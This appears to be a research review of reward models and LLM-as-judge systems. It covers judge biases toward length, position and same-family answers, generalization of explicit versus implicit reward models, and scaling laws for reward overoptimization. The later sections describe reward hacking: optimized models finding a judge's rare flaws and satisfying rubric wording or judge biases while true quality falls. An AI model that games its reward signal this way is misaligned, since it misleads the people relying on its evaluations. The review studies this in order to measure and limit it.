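An experiment with Hamiltonian cycles confirmed this. A Hamiltonian cycle is a route through a network that visits every point once and returns to the start, and checking one is much easier than finding one. After training, the implicit model distinguished valid cycles from invalid ones 99.3% of the time, compared with 98.0% for the explicit model, but it produced no valid cycles itself.

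The researchers instead attribute the gap to the way each type learns from a training pair. Let h(y) be the list of features that the language model computes for a prompt and answer y, and suppose that these features stay fixed. A small training step on a chosen answer y_c and a rejected answer y_r changes an explicit model's score for some other answer y by an amount proportional to

h(y) · (h(y_c) − h(y_r)).

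A new answer's score rises if its features are more like the chosen answer's than the rejected answer's. A paraphrase of the chosen answer has similar features, so its score rises too, even if the two share no words.

For an implicit reward model, the change also depends on which tokens the answers share. Making one token more probable leaves less probability for the alternatives, so training a model to answer "Yes" can make "Sure" less probable, although both express agreement.

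The clearest case is when every answer is a single token. With fixed features, each training pair changes an implicit reward model's relative probabilities only for the two tokens in that pair. Any two unseen tokens stay tied, so the model's accuracy on such pairs stays at exactly 50%, however long it trains. An explicit reward model can rank them correctly if the features that separated good answers from bad ones in training also separate the new answers.

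In a test with longer answers, explicit and implicit reward models were trained to prefer agreement with a series of statements. Both types scored 100% on the original wording. When the answers were paraphrased, the explicit models stayed at 100% but the implicit ones fell to about 2%, meaning they preferred the wrong paraphrase almost every time. The models' features were free to change during training, so the result does not depend on assuming they are fixed.

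Results on ordinary preference data were less one-sided. The next table gives average accuracy, in percent, for six language models with 1 to 8 billion parameters.

| Training data | Test | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| General chat | New examples from the same source | 75.2 | 64.6 |
| General chat | Paraphrased or translated answers | 66.5 | 60.2 |
| General chat | Math and code | 62.1 | 72.0 |
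| Math | New examples from the same source | 97.1 | 97.2 |
| Math | Math from another source | 98.8 | 51.5 |
| Math | Chat and code | 50.5 | 51.7 |

The results for the models trained on math fit the theory well. The implicit and explicit models tied on familiar data, but on math from another source, the implicit models' accuracy fell almost to chance while the explicit models remained nearly perfect.

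The chat results are harder to interpret. The explicit models' lead was smaller on paraphrased and translated answers than on the original answers. The researchers explain this by saying that even new examples from the same source use different words from the training examples, which already puts implicit models at a disadvantage.

On math and code, the implicit models trained on chat were ahead by almost ten points. The theory doesn't explain this, and the researchers leave the question open. Lin and colleagues did not test math or code, which may be why explicit models won so consistently in their experiments.

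A scalar output layer is therefore not a weakness in itself. Reward models with this layer and those that score an answer from its token probabilities both reduce the answer to one number, but the first type copes better with changes in wording because it works from features of the whole answer. The paper reaches the same main conclusions for a simple generative reward model, which reads an answer and scores it by the probability of replying "Yes" to a question about its quality.

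## Where specialized training wins and general judges fail

General judges have their own biases, some of which specialized training can correct. Reward models trained on broad enough data have also stayed ahead of general judges on benchmarks from other sources.

### Biases of general judges

*PRIMEAPE* (Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) compared twelve general judges with human annotators on 2,205 pairs of answers in seven languages. On average, the judges chose the longer answer 64.9% of the time and the annotators 60.2%. In verdicts on overall quality, this gap disappeared for answers of similar length and grew to 9.1 points when one answer was at least twice as long as the other. Longer answers usually contain more information, so length alone may not explain the gap.

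Smaller models also had a strong position bias. In 46% of comparisons, Qwen2.5-7B picked whichever answer came first, even after the two were swapped. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 hardly favored either position on average, but swapping the answers still changed 13% to 17% of their verdicts. Answer order can't affect a scalar reward model that scores each answer separately.

Judges also tend to favor answers from related models. Mikhailov and colleagues paired judges with models from their own families, and nine of the twelve pairs showed a self-preference of 5 to 11 points. The largest was GPT-5's preference for GPT-4's answers. *MM-JudgeBias* (2026) reports the same tendency in judges that read images as well as text. A company that uses its own model as a judge could therefore overrate its next model's answers.

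Asking several general judges may not help much, because they often make the same mistakes. The five best judges all disagreed with the annotator on 8.9% of the comparisons, and their majority vote did slightly worse than the best judge alone. Some of these shared mistakes may be errors in the human labels, since only one person labeled each pair before a reviewer checked it.

Position bias has almost disappeared from the newest general judges. Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, tested newer judges, including GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. They made one irrelevant change to a prompt at a time, counted how many verdicts changed, and subtracted the number that changed when they resent the original prompt. By this measure, swapping the order of the answers changed at most 6 verdicts per hundred for the five judges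 from 2026, compared with 37 and 21 for two older OpenAI models.

The 2026 judges still had other biases, often rejecting the better answer after the researchers gave it an emotional tone, added an invented citation or padded it. On questions with definite answers, padding and emotional rewriting lowered the judges' average accuracy from 94–98% to 77–84%. Some of these rejections may not be mistakes, because padding and fake citations are real flaws and an emotional rewrite may make an answer less clear.

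Further training can make such biases worse. Lukassen and colleagues also tested eight "typed decision models", which return a probability for each option instead of writing text. Most such models are language models fine-tuned to make decisions. All eight had a position bias. A false claim that most people preferred the worse answer changed 6% of verdicts for Qwen3.8-27B, but 26% and 27% for two decision models built on it. The decision models also don't explain their verdicts, which may matter more than the fine-tuning.

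### A trained judge of arguments

Specialized training seems to have corrected a bias of this sort in judges of philosophical arguments. *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2025) contains 951 critiques of short texts on subjects such as ethics, decision theory and AI safety. Six experts rated the critiques from 0 to 1, and one of the six, Emery Cooper, rated nearly all the critiques. Language models wrote about half the critiques, and those were disproportionately weak.

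*Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* (2026) describes a Qwen 3.6-27B model fine-tuned on a few hundred of these ratings. The trained judge ranked the test critiques more accurately than the untrained model did in all five train-test splits of the dataset.

Training helped most on very poor critiques. One test set contained 58 model-written critiques that the expert had rated .1 or lower. The untrained model scored 29% of them .9 or higher, while the trained judge scored none that high. The untrained model may have overrated them because it took fluent, confident writing as a sign of quality. However, Cooper and colleagues had used judge models to help select the model-written critiques, so the dataset probably contains unusually many that such judges overrate.

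The trained judge could also have learned a shortcut, distrusting anything that sounds machine-written. Cooper and colleagues warn that a judge could score well on their dataset by recognizing such differences in style. But this can't be the whole explanation, because the untrained model also gave 10% of the 42 worst human-written critiques a score of .9 or more, while the trained judge scored none of them that high. The trained judge also kept its advantage when the researchers reworded the critiques, although some superficial cues may survive rewording.

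All five test sets are close to the training data, since they contain the same kinds of text and largely reflect one person's ratings. Translating the critiques into Mandarin was a bigger change, and the trained judge then did worse than the untrained model on two of the five sets. Longer training seems to help. The table shows results for one test set, using a ranking error that counts a mistake more heavily when the expert ratings are further apart.

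| Judge | Error in English | Error in Mandarin |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | .111 | .098 |
| Trained for 3 passes | .076 | .084 |
| Trained for 12 passes | .053 | .055 |

More training therefore helped on both the original and the shifted cases. In Mahan and colleagues' experiments, by contrast, the judge that imitated explanations lost accuracy on unfamiliar cases with every round.

Claude Opus 4.8, with no training on these ratings, still ranked the critiques more accurately than the Qwen model fine-tuned for three passes. Fine-tuning closed only about half of the gap between the untrained Qwen model and Opus. So the specialized model beat a general judge of the same size but not a leading one, even on familiar cases.

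Training can also help a judge use knowledge it already has. *S2J* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2025) had general models solve problems and judge other models' answers to them. The models misjudged answers to between 14% and 37% of the problems they could solve. The researchers then trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model to solve each problem before comparing the answers, rewarding it for both a good solution and a correct verdict. After training on 20,000 preference pairs, its average accuracy over four benchmarks rose from 66.9% to 72.7%, with gains on all four.

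The training method also mattered. In the same comparison, a version of RM-R1, another trained judge, was 5 points more accurate than its base model on RewardBench but about 6 points less accurate on PPE Preference, a benchmark of real people's choices between answers.

### Broader training data

If narrow data causes crossovers, broader data should make them rarer. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng et al., 2025) tested this with 40 million preference pairs from more than 40 public sources, of which 26 million were kept. People checked a small part of the data using search engines and other tools. Language models then labeled many more pairs, using similar human-checked pairs as examples, and reward models helped filter the rest.

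The table compares two scalar reward models that the company Skywork built on the same 8-billion-parameter Llama model. Skywork trained the first, from 2024, on about 80,000 pairs and the second on the 26 million pairs.

| Benchmark | Skywork, 2024 | Skywork, 2025 | GPT-4o, prompted |
|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 93.1 | 96.4 | 86.7 |
| RewardBench 2 | 71.8 | 84.1 | 64.9 |
| PPE Preference | 62.2 | 77.3 | 67.7 |
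| PPE Correctness | 62.5 | 83.4 | 67.1 |
| RMB | 66.6 | 86.4 | 73.8 |
| RM-Bench | 64.7 | 92.8 | 73.1 |
| JudgeBench | 62.9 | 80.0 | 59.8 |

The 2024 model beat GPT-4o by more than six points on RewardBench but trailed it on four of the other benchmarks. The 2025 model beat GPT-4o on all seven benchmarks.

GPT-4o was already old by then, and a newer general judge did better on difficult problems. On JudgeBench, which has hard questions with checkable answers, OpenAI's o3-mini scored 86.2% at its highest reasoning setting. It judged every coding pair correctly, while the 2025 Skywork model got 78.6% of them right. But the Skywork model led on knowledge questions, 76.6% to 67.5%.

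In an earlier run, adding 12 million unchecked pairs did not improve the reward model, so more data was not enough by itself. When Liu and colleagues filtered a smaller set, filtering by language models alone raised the average score by 0.1 points, while filtering by people raised it by 2.3 points. The human judgments evidently contained information that the general models' verdicts lacked.

Greater variety doesn't always help either. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes how NVIDIA collected HelpSteer3's 40,476 human-labeled pairs, which cover general requests, science and mathematics, code, and conversations in 13 languages other than English. The researchers trained 70-billion-parameter Llama reward models on different parts of the data. In RM-Bench's hard pairs, the worse answer has the more elaborate style.

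| Training data | RM-Bench | RM-Bench, hard pairs | RM-Bench, code | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All of HelpSteer3 | 78.5 | 71.9 | 66.1 | 68.9 |
| English parts (general, science, code) | 79.9 | 71.1 | 69.3 | 73.7 |
| Other languages only | 82.4 | 80.0 | 66.8 | 69.4 |
| Science only | 78.4 | 70.1 | 68.5 | 68.9 |
| Code only | 73.5 | 52.2 | 65.5 | 72.0 |
| HelpSteer2 (earlier, smaller, English) | 77.3 | 64.5 | 63.7 | 68.6 |

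The full dataset is more than four times the size of HelpSteer2 and far more varied, but it raised the overall scores by only 1.2 and 0.3 points. Training on the non-English part alone, a fifth of the data, gave a better RM-Bench score than training on the full dataset.

The non-English data seems to have helped because the model trained on it relied less on length. When both answers were concise, the English and non-English models were each right about 85% of the time. When only the worse answer was long, the English model's accuracy fell to 60% and the non-English model's to 78%. The choice of data therefore mattered more than its quantity or variety, because only some of the data taught the shortcut of judging answers by length.

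Training on code alone produced a poor judge of code, three points worse than training on science pairs. The reason this time was a mismatch in standards. NVIDIA had asked annotators to consider comments and coding style as well as correctness, while the benchmarks tested only whether the code worked.

### Benchmarks that resemble the training data

A reward model's lead on a benchmark is weak evidence of generalization if the benchmark resembles its training data. This is a particular problem with RewardBench. Wang and colleagues point out that its correct math answers put the result in a box while the incorrect ones use another format, so a judge can tell them apart without checking the math. GPT-4 also chose the preferred answers for some of the harder chat questions, which favors reward models trained on GPT-4's preferences. Liu and colleagues found that 16 of the top 20 reward models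 on RewardBench shared a base model or had very similar training data.

Jian, Ruan and colleagues (2025) note in *PaTaRM* that Skywork's 2024 reward model scored 92.5% on RewardBench but only 70.1% on RM-Bench. They caution that the Skywork results may be contaminated, meaning that test cases may have been in the training data. Their own training set was mostly a subset of Skywork's, so the same concern may apply to their models.

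They trained two kinds of judge on that data, an ordinary scalar reward model and PaTaRM, which writes criteria suited to the question and scores each answer against them. During training, PaTaRM earns a reward for scoring the preferred answer above the rejected answer's average score, and for scoring the rejected answer below the preferred answer's average score.

| Judge | RewardBench | RM-Bench |
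|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 78.1 | 71.0 |
| Qwen3-8B, scalar | 86.3 | 70.3 |
| Qwen3-8B, PaTaRM | 84.3 | 78.7 |
| Qwen3-14B, untrained | 81.9 | 73.2 |
| Qwen3-14B, scalar | 89.9 | 70.9 |
| Qwen3-14B, PaTaRM | 87.2 | 80.3 |
| GPT-4o, prompted | 79.0 | 60.6 |

The scalar models scored eight points higher than the untrained models on RewardBench but slightly lower on RM-Bench. If RewardBench counts as in-distribution, this is another small crossover. PaTaRM, trained on the same preference data, beat the untrained models on both benchmarks, so that data could produce either result.

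Jian and colleagues conclude that general-purpose models lag well behind specialized ones as judges. Besides Qwen3, the general-purpose models they tested were all from 2024 (GPT-4o, two Gemini 1.5 models and DeepSeek-V3). The results may also depend heavily on the setup. GPT-4o scored 60.6% on RM-Bench in their test but 73.1% in the Skywork comparison and 72.5% in *RightDiff*. The choice of prompt and model version can therefore change a score by more than many of the reported gaps between trained and prompted judges.

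The same caution applies to *RightDiff*'s own result. Its 8-billion-parameter judge averaged 81.1% over RewardBench and RM-Bench, compared with 79.6% for GPT-4o. The entire advantage came from RM-Bench, since GPT-4o scored slightly higher on RewardBench (86.7% to 86.1%). That version of GPT-4o was more than two years old when the paper appeared in November 2026. The judge's training data included Skywork's 80,000 pairs and HelpSteer3. The judge first learned from evaluations written by a much larger general model, Qwen3.5-397B, which the paper's main comparison doesn't include.

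*RightDiff* compares training methods on the same 8-billion-parameter model. The judge lists the differences between two answers, picks out those that matter, and turns them into criteria. It first learned to do this by imitation. Further training that rewarded only the correctness of its verdicts raised its RewardBench score from 84.2% to 85.4% but lowered its RM-Bench score from 73.5% to 71.8%. When the reward also depended on finding the right differences, the scores rose to 86.1% and 76.1%. Apparently, rewarding a judge for correct verdicts it reached for bad reasons helps it less on new cases.

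### Standards that a general judge doesn't know

A company's policy or a group's taste may differ from what most people would prefer. NVIDIA's preference for well-commented code is one example. Suppose a group of users disagrees with the usual standard on 20% of pairs. A general judge that applies the usual standard perfectly will be right only 80% of the time for this group. A reward model trained on the group's choices will do better if its error rate is below 20%, even if it is a worse judge in every other setting. Developers can put some of these standards into a prompt or rubric, but others are recorded only in people's past choices.

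Conventions for calling a tie can also be specific to a dataset. In Mikhailov and colleagues' data, annotators called a tie in 95% of safety judgments and 72% of truthfulness judgments, far more often than the general judges did. A baseline that always gave the most common label for each criterion and language matched the annotators 66.0% of the time. Only one of the twelve general judges, Gemini 2.5 Pro, did better, with 68.8%. The baseline's score shows how much agreement a judge can lose by not knowing the annotators' conventions, which a small sample of labels could reveal. However, the baseline took its label frequencies from the test data, and it is useless for choosing between answers because it ignores them.

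*RMGAP* tests whether judges can adapt to a standard once they know it. For each of 1,097 tasks, language models wrote four answers that differ in qualities such as formality, length and technical detail. For each answer, they then wrote a request that it fits better than the other three do, along with two rewordings of that request. A judge that ignored the preference stated in the request would always rank the four answers the same way, so it would get exactly half of the pairs right and pick the best answer exactly a quarter of the time.

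| Judge | Correct pairs | Best of four | Same ranking after rewording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork, 2025 (8-billion-parameter Qwen3) | 70.0 | 49.2 | 58.0 |
| Qwen3-235B, ranking all four together | 69.8 | 49.3 | 16.3 |
| Qwen3-235B, scoring each answer separately | 58.1 | 34.6 | 40.0 |

The scalar reward model was as accurate as a general judge almost 30 times its size, and its rankings were much more stable when the wording changed. Stable rankings aren't necessarily accurate, however. Two models trained with DPO were also fairly stable, keeping the same ranking 56% and 59% of the time, but they picked the best answer only about 30% of the time because the stated preference had little effect on their rankings.

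These results show that a scalar reward model can adjust to a stated standard about as well as a large general judge. But language models invented all the preferences, and every preference was in the prompt, so the results aren't evidence that specialized training taught the Skywork model anybody's local standard.

*RMGAP* also later tested the effect of Skywork's broader data. Among the models built on Llama, the 2025 version got 68.0% of pairs right and its predecessor got 64.7%. This gain of about three points is much smaller than the average gain of almost 17 points on the seven earlier benchmarks. Those benchmarks may resemble the new training data more closely than *RMGAP* does, or broad data may do less to teach a reward model to follow a stated style preference.

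## Training against a judge as a source of shift

Training a language model against a judge makes the model produce more of the answers that the judge overrates. Such answers may be rare in both the judge's own training data and the benchmarks developers use to check its accuracy.

### How optimization finds a judge's mistakes

Suppose one answer in a thousand has a flaw that makes a judge score it above every answer without the flaw. Only about 0.2% of random pairs include a flawed answer, so the flaw lowers the judge's accuracy on a benchmark by at most 0.2 percentage points. But if a developer generates 1,000 answers to a question and keeps the one with the highest score, that answer has the flaw 63% of the time. A preference dataset of 10,000 random pairs would contain only about 20 flawed answers from which a reward model could learn to avoid the judge's mistake.

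Best-of-n sampling keeps the highest-scoring of n answers without changing the language model. Reinforcement learning does change the model, so it can make a flaw that once appeared in one in a thousand answers common.

Some errors are much less harmful. Suppose a judge's score is the true quality of an answer plus an unrelated random error, both normally distributed with a variance of 1. This judge ranks 75% of pairs correctly. The highest-scoring of 100 answers scores 3.5 points above average, but its true quality is only 1.8 points above average. For the highest-scoring of 10,000, the figures are 5.4 and 2.7. The score exaggerates the gain by a factor of two however many answers are compared, but choosing from more answers still finds better ones.

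True quality falls only if the judge is systematically wrong about the answers that score highest. The earlier straight-line model of length is an example, because optimization favors the long answers that the model ranks backwards.

### The laws of overoptimization

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured this effect at OpenAI. Paying people to rate answers throughout training would have cost too much, so the researchers used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters to define which answers were better. They labeled 100,000 pairs of answers with it and trained smaller "proxy" reward models on 90,000 of them. They then optimized a language model's answers against each proxy and checked the results with the gold model.

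To measure how far optimization had moved the language model, they used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. This is the average of

log[π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)]

over the optimized model's answers, where π₀ and π are again the probabilities of an answer before and after. The unit is the nat. For best-of-n sampling, the divergence depends only on n and equals log n − (n − 1)/n.

Let d be the square root of the divergence. Gao and colleagues found that the true reward, relative to the starting model, closely follows

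- d(a − bd) for best-of-n sampling
- d(a − b log d) for reinforcement learning

The constants a and b are positive and differ between the two methods. In both laws, the true reward first rises and then falls, while the proxy's score keeps rising.

For best-of-n, the peak is at d = a/(2b). If a = 1 and b = 0.25, the peak is at d = 2, which corresponds to a divergence of 4 nats, or about 147 samples.

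| Samples per question | Divergence (nats) | d | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.80 | .64 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 1.35 | .90 |
| 147 | 4.00 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 2.43 | .95 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 3.16 | .66 |

With these constants, most of the benefit comes from the first 16 samples, and the decline after the peak is slow. The chosen answer would become no better than a random one only at about 24 million samples per question.

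Gao and colleagues chose the form of the best-of-n law using results for up to 1,000 samples, and the law then correctly predicted results for up to 60,000. The law for reinforcement learning is less secure. It implies an infinitely steep rise at the start of training, so it can't be exactly right there.

"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" suggests that a and b reflect different kinds of error. Random errors make the proxy overstate its gains, which lowers a. Answers unlike those in the proxy's training data cause the decline in true reward, and so account for most of b.

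The laws describe averages, and results for a single question can be erratic. In one example, the question was "What is full of holes but still holds water?" A very small proxy selected "A sponge" from the language model's first ten answers. From 100 answers, it selected one about a tornado, which the gold model scored much lower. From 30,000, it selected a pothole, which the gold model scored slightly higher than the sponge.

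The method's main limitation is that it measures only how far the proxy departs from the gold model. The gold model can itself depart from human judgment, as its preference for potholes suggests, and the method doesn't measure by how much.

### What moves the peak

Larger proxies were more robust. As their size grew from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, *b* fell steadily for both methods. For reinforcement learning, the same value of *a* fitted every size, so the fall in *b* accounted for all the improvement.

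Changing b moves the peak much further in the law for reinforcement learning, where the peak is at d = e^(a/b − 1). If a is 1, halving b from .5 to .25 moves the best-of-n peak from d = 1 to d = 2, but moves the reinforcement learning peak from 2.7 to 20. The 20 is probably too far from the data to trust, but it shows why a slightly better reward model might support much longer training.

More preference data also raised the true reward and reduced overoptimization, though a and b did not follow a clean pattern. Below about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size were barely better than chance. Repeating the data barely helped. With 2,000 comparisons, the loss on new pairs was .686 after one pass and .684 after four, compared with .693 for guessing. One pass through 8,000 comparisons gave a loss of .655.

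A language model with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimization than one with 1.2 billion because it started out better, but its true reward peaked at almost the same divergence. Adding a penalty for moving away from the starting model, which is standard practice in RLHF, worked like stopping early and did not raise the true reward available at a given divergence. Gao and colleagues warn that the penalty result may depend on their training settings.

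They also calculated the effect of collecting new labels and retraining the reward model along the way. Splitting the same total distance d into k rounds would add b·d·log k to the true reward. With a = 1 and b = .5, four rounds would raise the true reward at the old peak from 1.4 to 3.2. This assumes that a and b stay the same in every round and that the distances add up. They tested neither assumption.

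Later work has extended and partly revised the laws. The law for reinforcement learning also fits DPO and similar methods, according to *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024). In those experiments, correcting for answer length, the best-known shortcut, did not prevent overoptimization and may have made it worse.

The main revision concerns the amount of data, for which Gao and colleagues had found no law. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, prove an upper limit on how much optimization can achieve with M comparisons and a divergence of K:

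gain ≤ σ√(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}).

Here σ is the standard deviation of true reward among possible answers, and p is the share of those answers that suit a given prompt. M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, of which about 2pM suit the prompt. Even perfect use of the data can't do better than picking the best answer the data covers. If quality follows a bell curve, the best of N random answers is at most about √(2 log N) standard deviations above average.

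The limit suggests optimizing further as data grows, with K rising in step with log M. A hundred times as much data justifies about 4.6 (log 100) more nats of divergence. But if the gain is proportional to √(log M), going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 increases it by only 40%.

Aouad and colleagues measured how the highest true reward a proxy could reach grew with M, the number of comparisons it was trained on. They used a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, with M ranging from 600 to 300,000. For the smallest proxy, a curve based on √(log M) fitted the results with an R² of .992, compared with .990 for log M and .571 for M. The reward therefore clearly grows slowly with M, but the exact formula is less certain.

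Their theory is better at explaining why the benefits of optimization run out than why they reverse. In their proof that a gain close to the limit is possible, the proxy's score is the best estimate of true reward that the data allows. Optimizing against such a proxy can stop helping but can't do harm on average. The decline that Gao and colleagues observed requires a proxy that is overconfident about unfamiliar answers. The theory also assumes that each answer's quality is unrelated to any other's, whereas a reward model learns from features that many answers share.

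### Whether general judges hold up better

If a general judge was never trained on the local preferences, a language model optimized against it can't exploit chance patterns in them. The model can still exploit the judge's other errors, and it needs only one, such as the preference for padding that Lukassen and colleagues found in judges from 2026.

Overoptimization does occur with written criteria. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) describes models trained on rubric scores and tested on questions from another source. In a medical run, the score on difficult HealthBench questions peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and was lower by step 600, while the proxy's score on the same questions climbed to 72%. In a science run, the score fell 22 points from its peak. *RubricArmor* (2026) also reports that models can learn to satisfy a rubric's literal wording, or exploit the biases of the judge applying it, while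 overall quality declines.

Judges may hold up better under training if they reason before giving a verdict. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) compares judges that reason with judges that don't, using a stronger language model as the gold judge. When models were trained against judges that don't reason, their training scores rose but their gold scores eventually fell, which is the familiar pattern. Models trained against reasoning judges earned very high gold scores. But the gold judge is also a language model, so these scores could mean that the answers were excellent or that they fooled both judges.

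The most favorable result for a general judge comes from mathematics. In *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026) used a 26-billion-parameter judge that their company had trained to make many kinds of decisions, but not on preference data. The judge estimated the probability that a solution was correct without seeing the right answer. The researchers adjusted these probabilities using 1,024 labeled solutions, then used them as the reward for training a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model.

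| Reward | Accuracy on MATH500 |
|---|---|
| No training | 72.2% |
| Random numbers | about 72.9% |
| The judge's probability | 76.8% |
| The answer key | 76.9% |

Training on the judge's scores worked as well as training on the answer key, and the researchers saw no sign of overoptimization. But training lasted only 100 steps, and the judge was about 15 times the size of the model it trained. When they trained only on problems that the small model usually failed, the judge was overconfident, giving solutions an average 28% probability of being correct when only 17% were. The trained model still improved to 74.1%, compared with 75.3% for training on the answer key.

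General judges did less well in the checklist study by Viswanathan and colleagues, where training on their overall verdicts mostly made the model worse. But the study used a single round of DPO, so it measures how useful the verdicts were rather than how long they stayed useful.

Leading developers have nevertheless moved toward judges that generate text. Agnihotri and Kapoor report that DeepSeek-V4 replaced scalar reward models with a generative one guided by rubrics, and that the model being trained serves as the judge. Kimi K3's judge writes a rubric and ranks answers in a tournament. These choices suggest that such judges are useful in practice, but the developers may have adopted them for flexibility rather than resistance to overoptimization.

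### Proxies that learn from fresh feedback

*Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (Ye and Benton, May 2026) compares prompted and fine-tuned judges under sustained optimization. Both kinds of judge start from the same model. Ye and Benton trained Qwen3-8B to write short stories and Claude Haiku 4.5 to plan alignment research experiments. A stronger Claude model stood in for a human expert, critiquing each answer and grading it from 0 to 100. The proxy judge was another copy of the model being trained.

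Training directly on the expert's grades raised them by 39 points for stories and 18 for research plans. Ye and Benton treated these gains as the most that training could achieve and measured what share of them each proxy could recover with fewer expert grades.

They gave the prompted proxy a rubric or graded examples in its instructions and trained against its scores. The expert periodically graded about 100 new answers. If the expert's grades had dropped significantly, they stopped training, collected new critiques and rewrote the proxy's prompt. They trained the fine-tuned proxy to reproduce the expert's critiques and grades, and repeated this on new answers every few hundred steps.

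| How the proxy learned from the expert | Gain recovered, stories | Gain recovered, research plans |
|---|---|---|
| Not at all (plain prompt) | 8% | 39% |
| Rubric in the prompt | up to 35% | about 35% |
| Graded examples for each task in the prompt | about 35% | no improvement |
| Fine-tuning, less feedback | about 80% | 100% |
| Fine-tuning, more feedback | 100% | 100% |

Fine-tuning clearly outperformed prompting on both tasks. Prompting needed less data, but not by enough to make up for its weaker results. The story rubrics needed about 3,000 expert grades, a fiftieth of the number used in direct training. The smallest fine-tuning run for stories used about a twentieth of the direct-training number and recovered more than twice as much of the gain as the rubrics did. For research plans, rewriting the rubric did no better than the plain prompt.

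The prompted proxies also got harder to repair. After the first round of training on stories, new rubrics no longer helped much, and the proxy gave nearly all the new answers high scores. Graded examples shared across all tasks led to overoptimization even sooner than rubrics did.

The specialized judge lasted longer under optimization than a general judge of the same size, which is strong evidence against the idea that a judge lasts longer because nobody has trained it on the task. But the specialized judge's training data kept up with the shift, an advantage that the reward models in earlier comparisons lacked.

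Ye and Benton tested how much this mattered by rerunning the story training from the beginning with proxies from different rounds. Proxies from the second and third rounds recovered the whole gain, but the first-round proxy, which had seen only the original model's answers, did not. Testing the proxies on the original model's answers would have missed this difference, because they all agreed with the expert about equally well on those answers. After several hundred training steps, the proxies from later rounds agreed with the expert more.

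One specialized judge failed even with fresh data. A proxy with a scalar output layer, trained on just as many of the expert's grades but none of its critiques, led to overoptimization within 200 steps in every round. Each update restored its agreement with the expert, but the agreement soon collapsed again. This proxy differed from the successful ones in both its output format and its training data, so the experiment doesn't show which difference caused the failure. The critiques do seem to contain most of the useful information, since a proxy that learned from critiques without grades did as well as one that learned from both.

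Fine-tuning also needs a fairly large first batch of examples. Fine-tuning on a small batch reduced the story proxy's agreement with the expert. A developer who can get only a few hundred expert critiques might therefore do better with a prompt.

The study covers two tasks, with one or two runs per method. Its expert was also a prompted general judge, much stronger than the proxies. Training against the expert kept raising its grades, but those grades defined success, so the study could not detect overoptimization against the expert. One warning sign was that the model's answers lost their variety when training on the expert's grades went on too long, and Ye and Benton had to cut the runs short.

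### Whether accuracy predicts training results

Developers usually choose a reward model by its accuracy on fixed pairs, because training a language model with every candidate is expensive. Two studies have checked how well this works.

Frick, Li and colleagues (2024), in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, introduced Preference Proxy Evaluations, the source of the PPE tests used earlier. They had nine popular reward models each pick preferred answers to the same 8,000 prompts, then used DPO to train a separate copy of Llama 3.1 8B on each set of choices. Visitors to Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare anonymous chatbots, cast 12,190 votes on the trained models' answers.

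The choice of reward model affected how well the trained models did. The best of the nine scored 1216 on the site's rating scale and the worst 1172, so people would prefer the best to the worst in about 56% of comparisons. Four of the nine did no better than the original Llama model, which scored 1178. The largest reward model, with 340 billion parameters, produced the worst result.

Accuracy on human preferences was the best predictor of these ratings, with a correlation of .77. Accuracy on questions with checkable answers predicted them less well. Scores on the original RewardBench correlated negatively with the ratings, but Frick and colleagues had picked the nine reward models partly for their high RewardBench scores, which can hide or reverse a relationship.

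A reward model's weakest categories were slightly more informative than its average, and focusing on them raised the correlation to .80. Frick and colleagues suggest that a language model can exploit any area where its judge is weak. This is consistent with how best-of-n sampling finds rare flaws.

With only nine models, a rough 95% interval for the correlation of .77 runs from .22 to .95. The researchers also compared dozens of measures, and the highest correlation among many tends to be an overestimate. The test also favored accuracy, because the preference pairs, most of the training prompts and the final votes all came from Chatbot Arena. DPO learns from a fixed set of answers, so the model has less opportunity to exploit its judge than it would in reinforcement learning.

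In *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) compared best-of-n sampling with reinforcement learning. In their benchmark, a reward model has to pick the one correct answer out of four. Most of the prompts came from real users and had not been used in earlier benchmarks. They also had 113 reward models choose the best of 16 answers to questions from seven other benchmarks. Each model's average score on those seven had a correlation of .87 with its accuracy on RewardBench 2.

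In reinforcement learning, however, a more accurate reward model did not always lead to a higher final score. Malik and colleagues used 17 reward models to train Tulu 3, a version of Llama that started with an average score of 54.1 on nine tests. Very inaccurate reward models gave worse results. But when the reward model and its training prompts suited the language model, accuracies from 49.8% to 68.5% all led to about the same final score, close to the 60.3 that DPO achieved with the same preference data.

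Some of the most accurate reward models did much worse. Results dropped sharply when the reward model came from a different branch of the Llama family than the model in training, or when its preference data covered different prompts. Malik and colleagues conclude that accuracy is necessary but not sufficient. They advise developers to apply the recipe of a top-scoring reward model to their own model and prompts instead of using the finished reward model.

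The two results are compatible because best-of-16 sampling is mild optimization. Every answer still comes from the unchanged language model, and the divergence from that model is only 1.84 nats. Reinforcement learning can shift the model much further, to answers that no benchmark contains.

*When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) points out that accuracy also gives all mistakes equal weight, although some affect training far more than others. According to *Chasing the Tail* (2025), a judge's accuracy on the best answers matters most. Suppose a judge ranks all answers correctly except that it reverses the order of the top tenth. Only 1% of random pairs contain two answers from that tenth, so the judge's accuracy is 99%. But when it picks the best of 100 answers, its choice is typically around the 91st percentile in quality, while a perfect judge's would be around the 99th.

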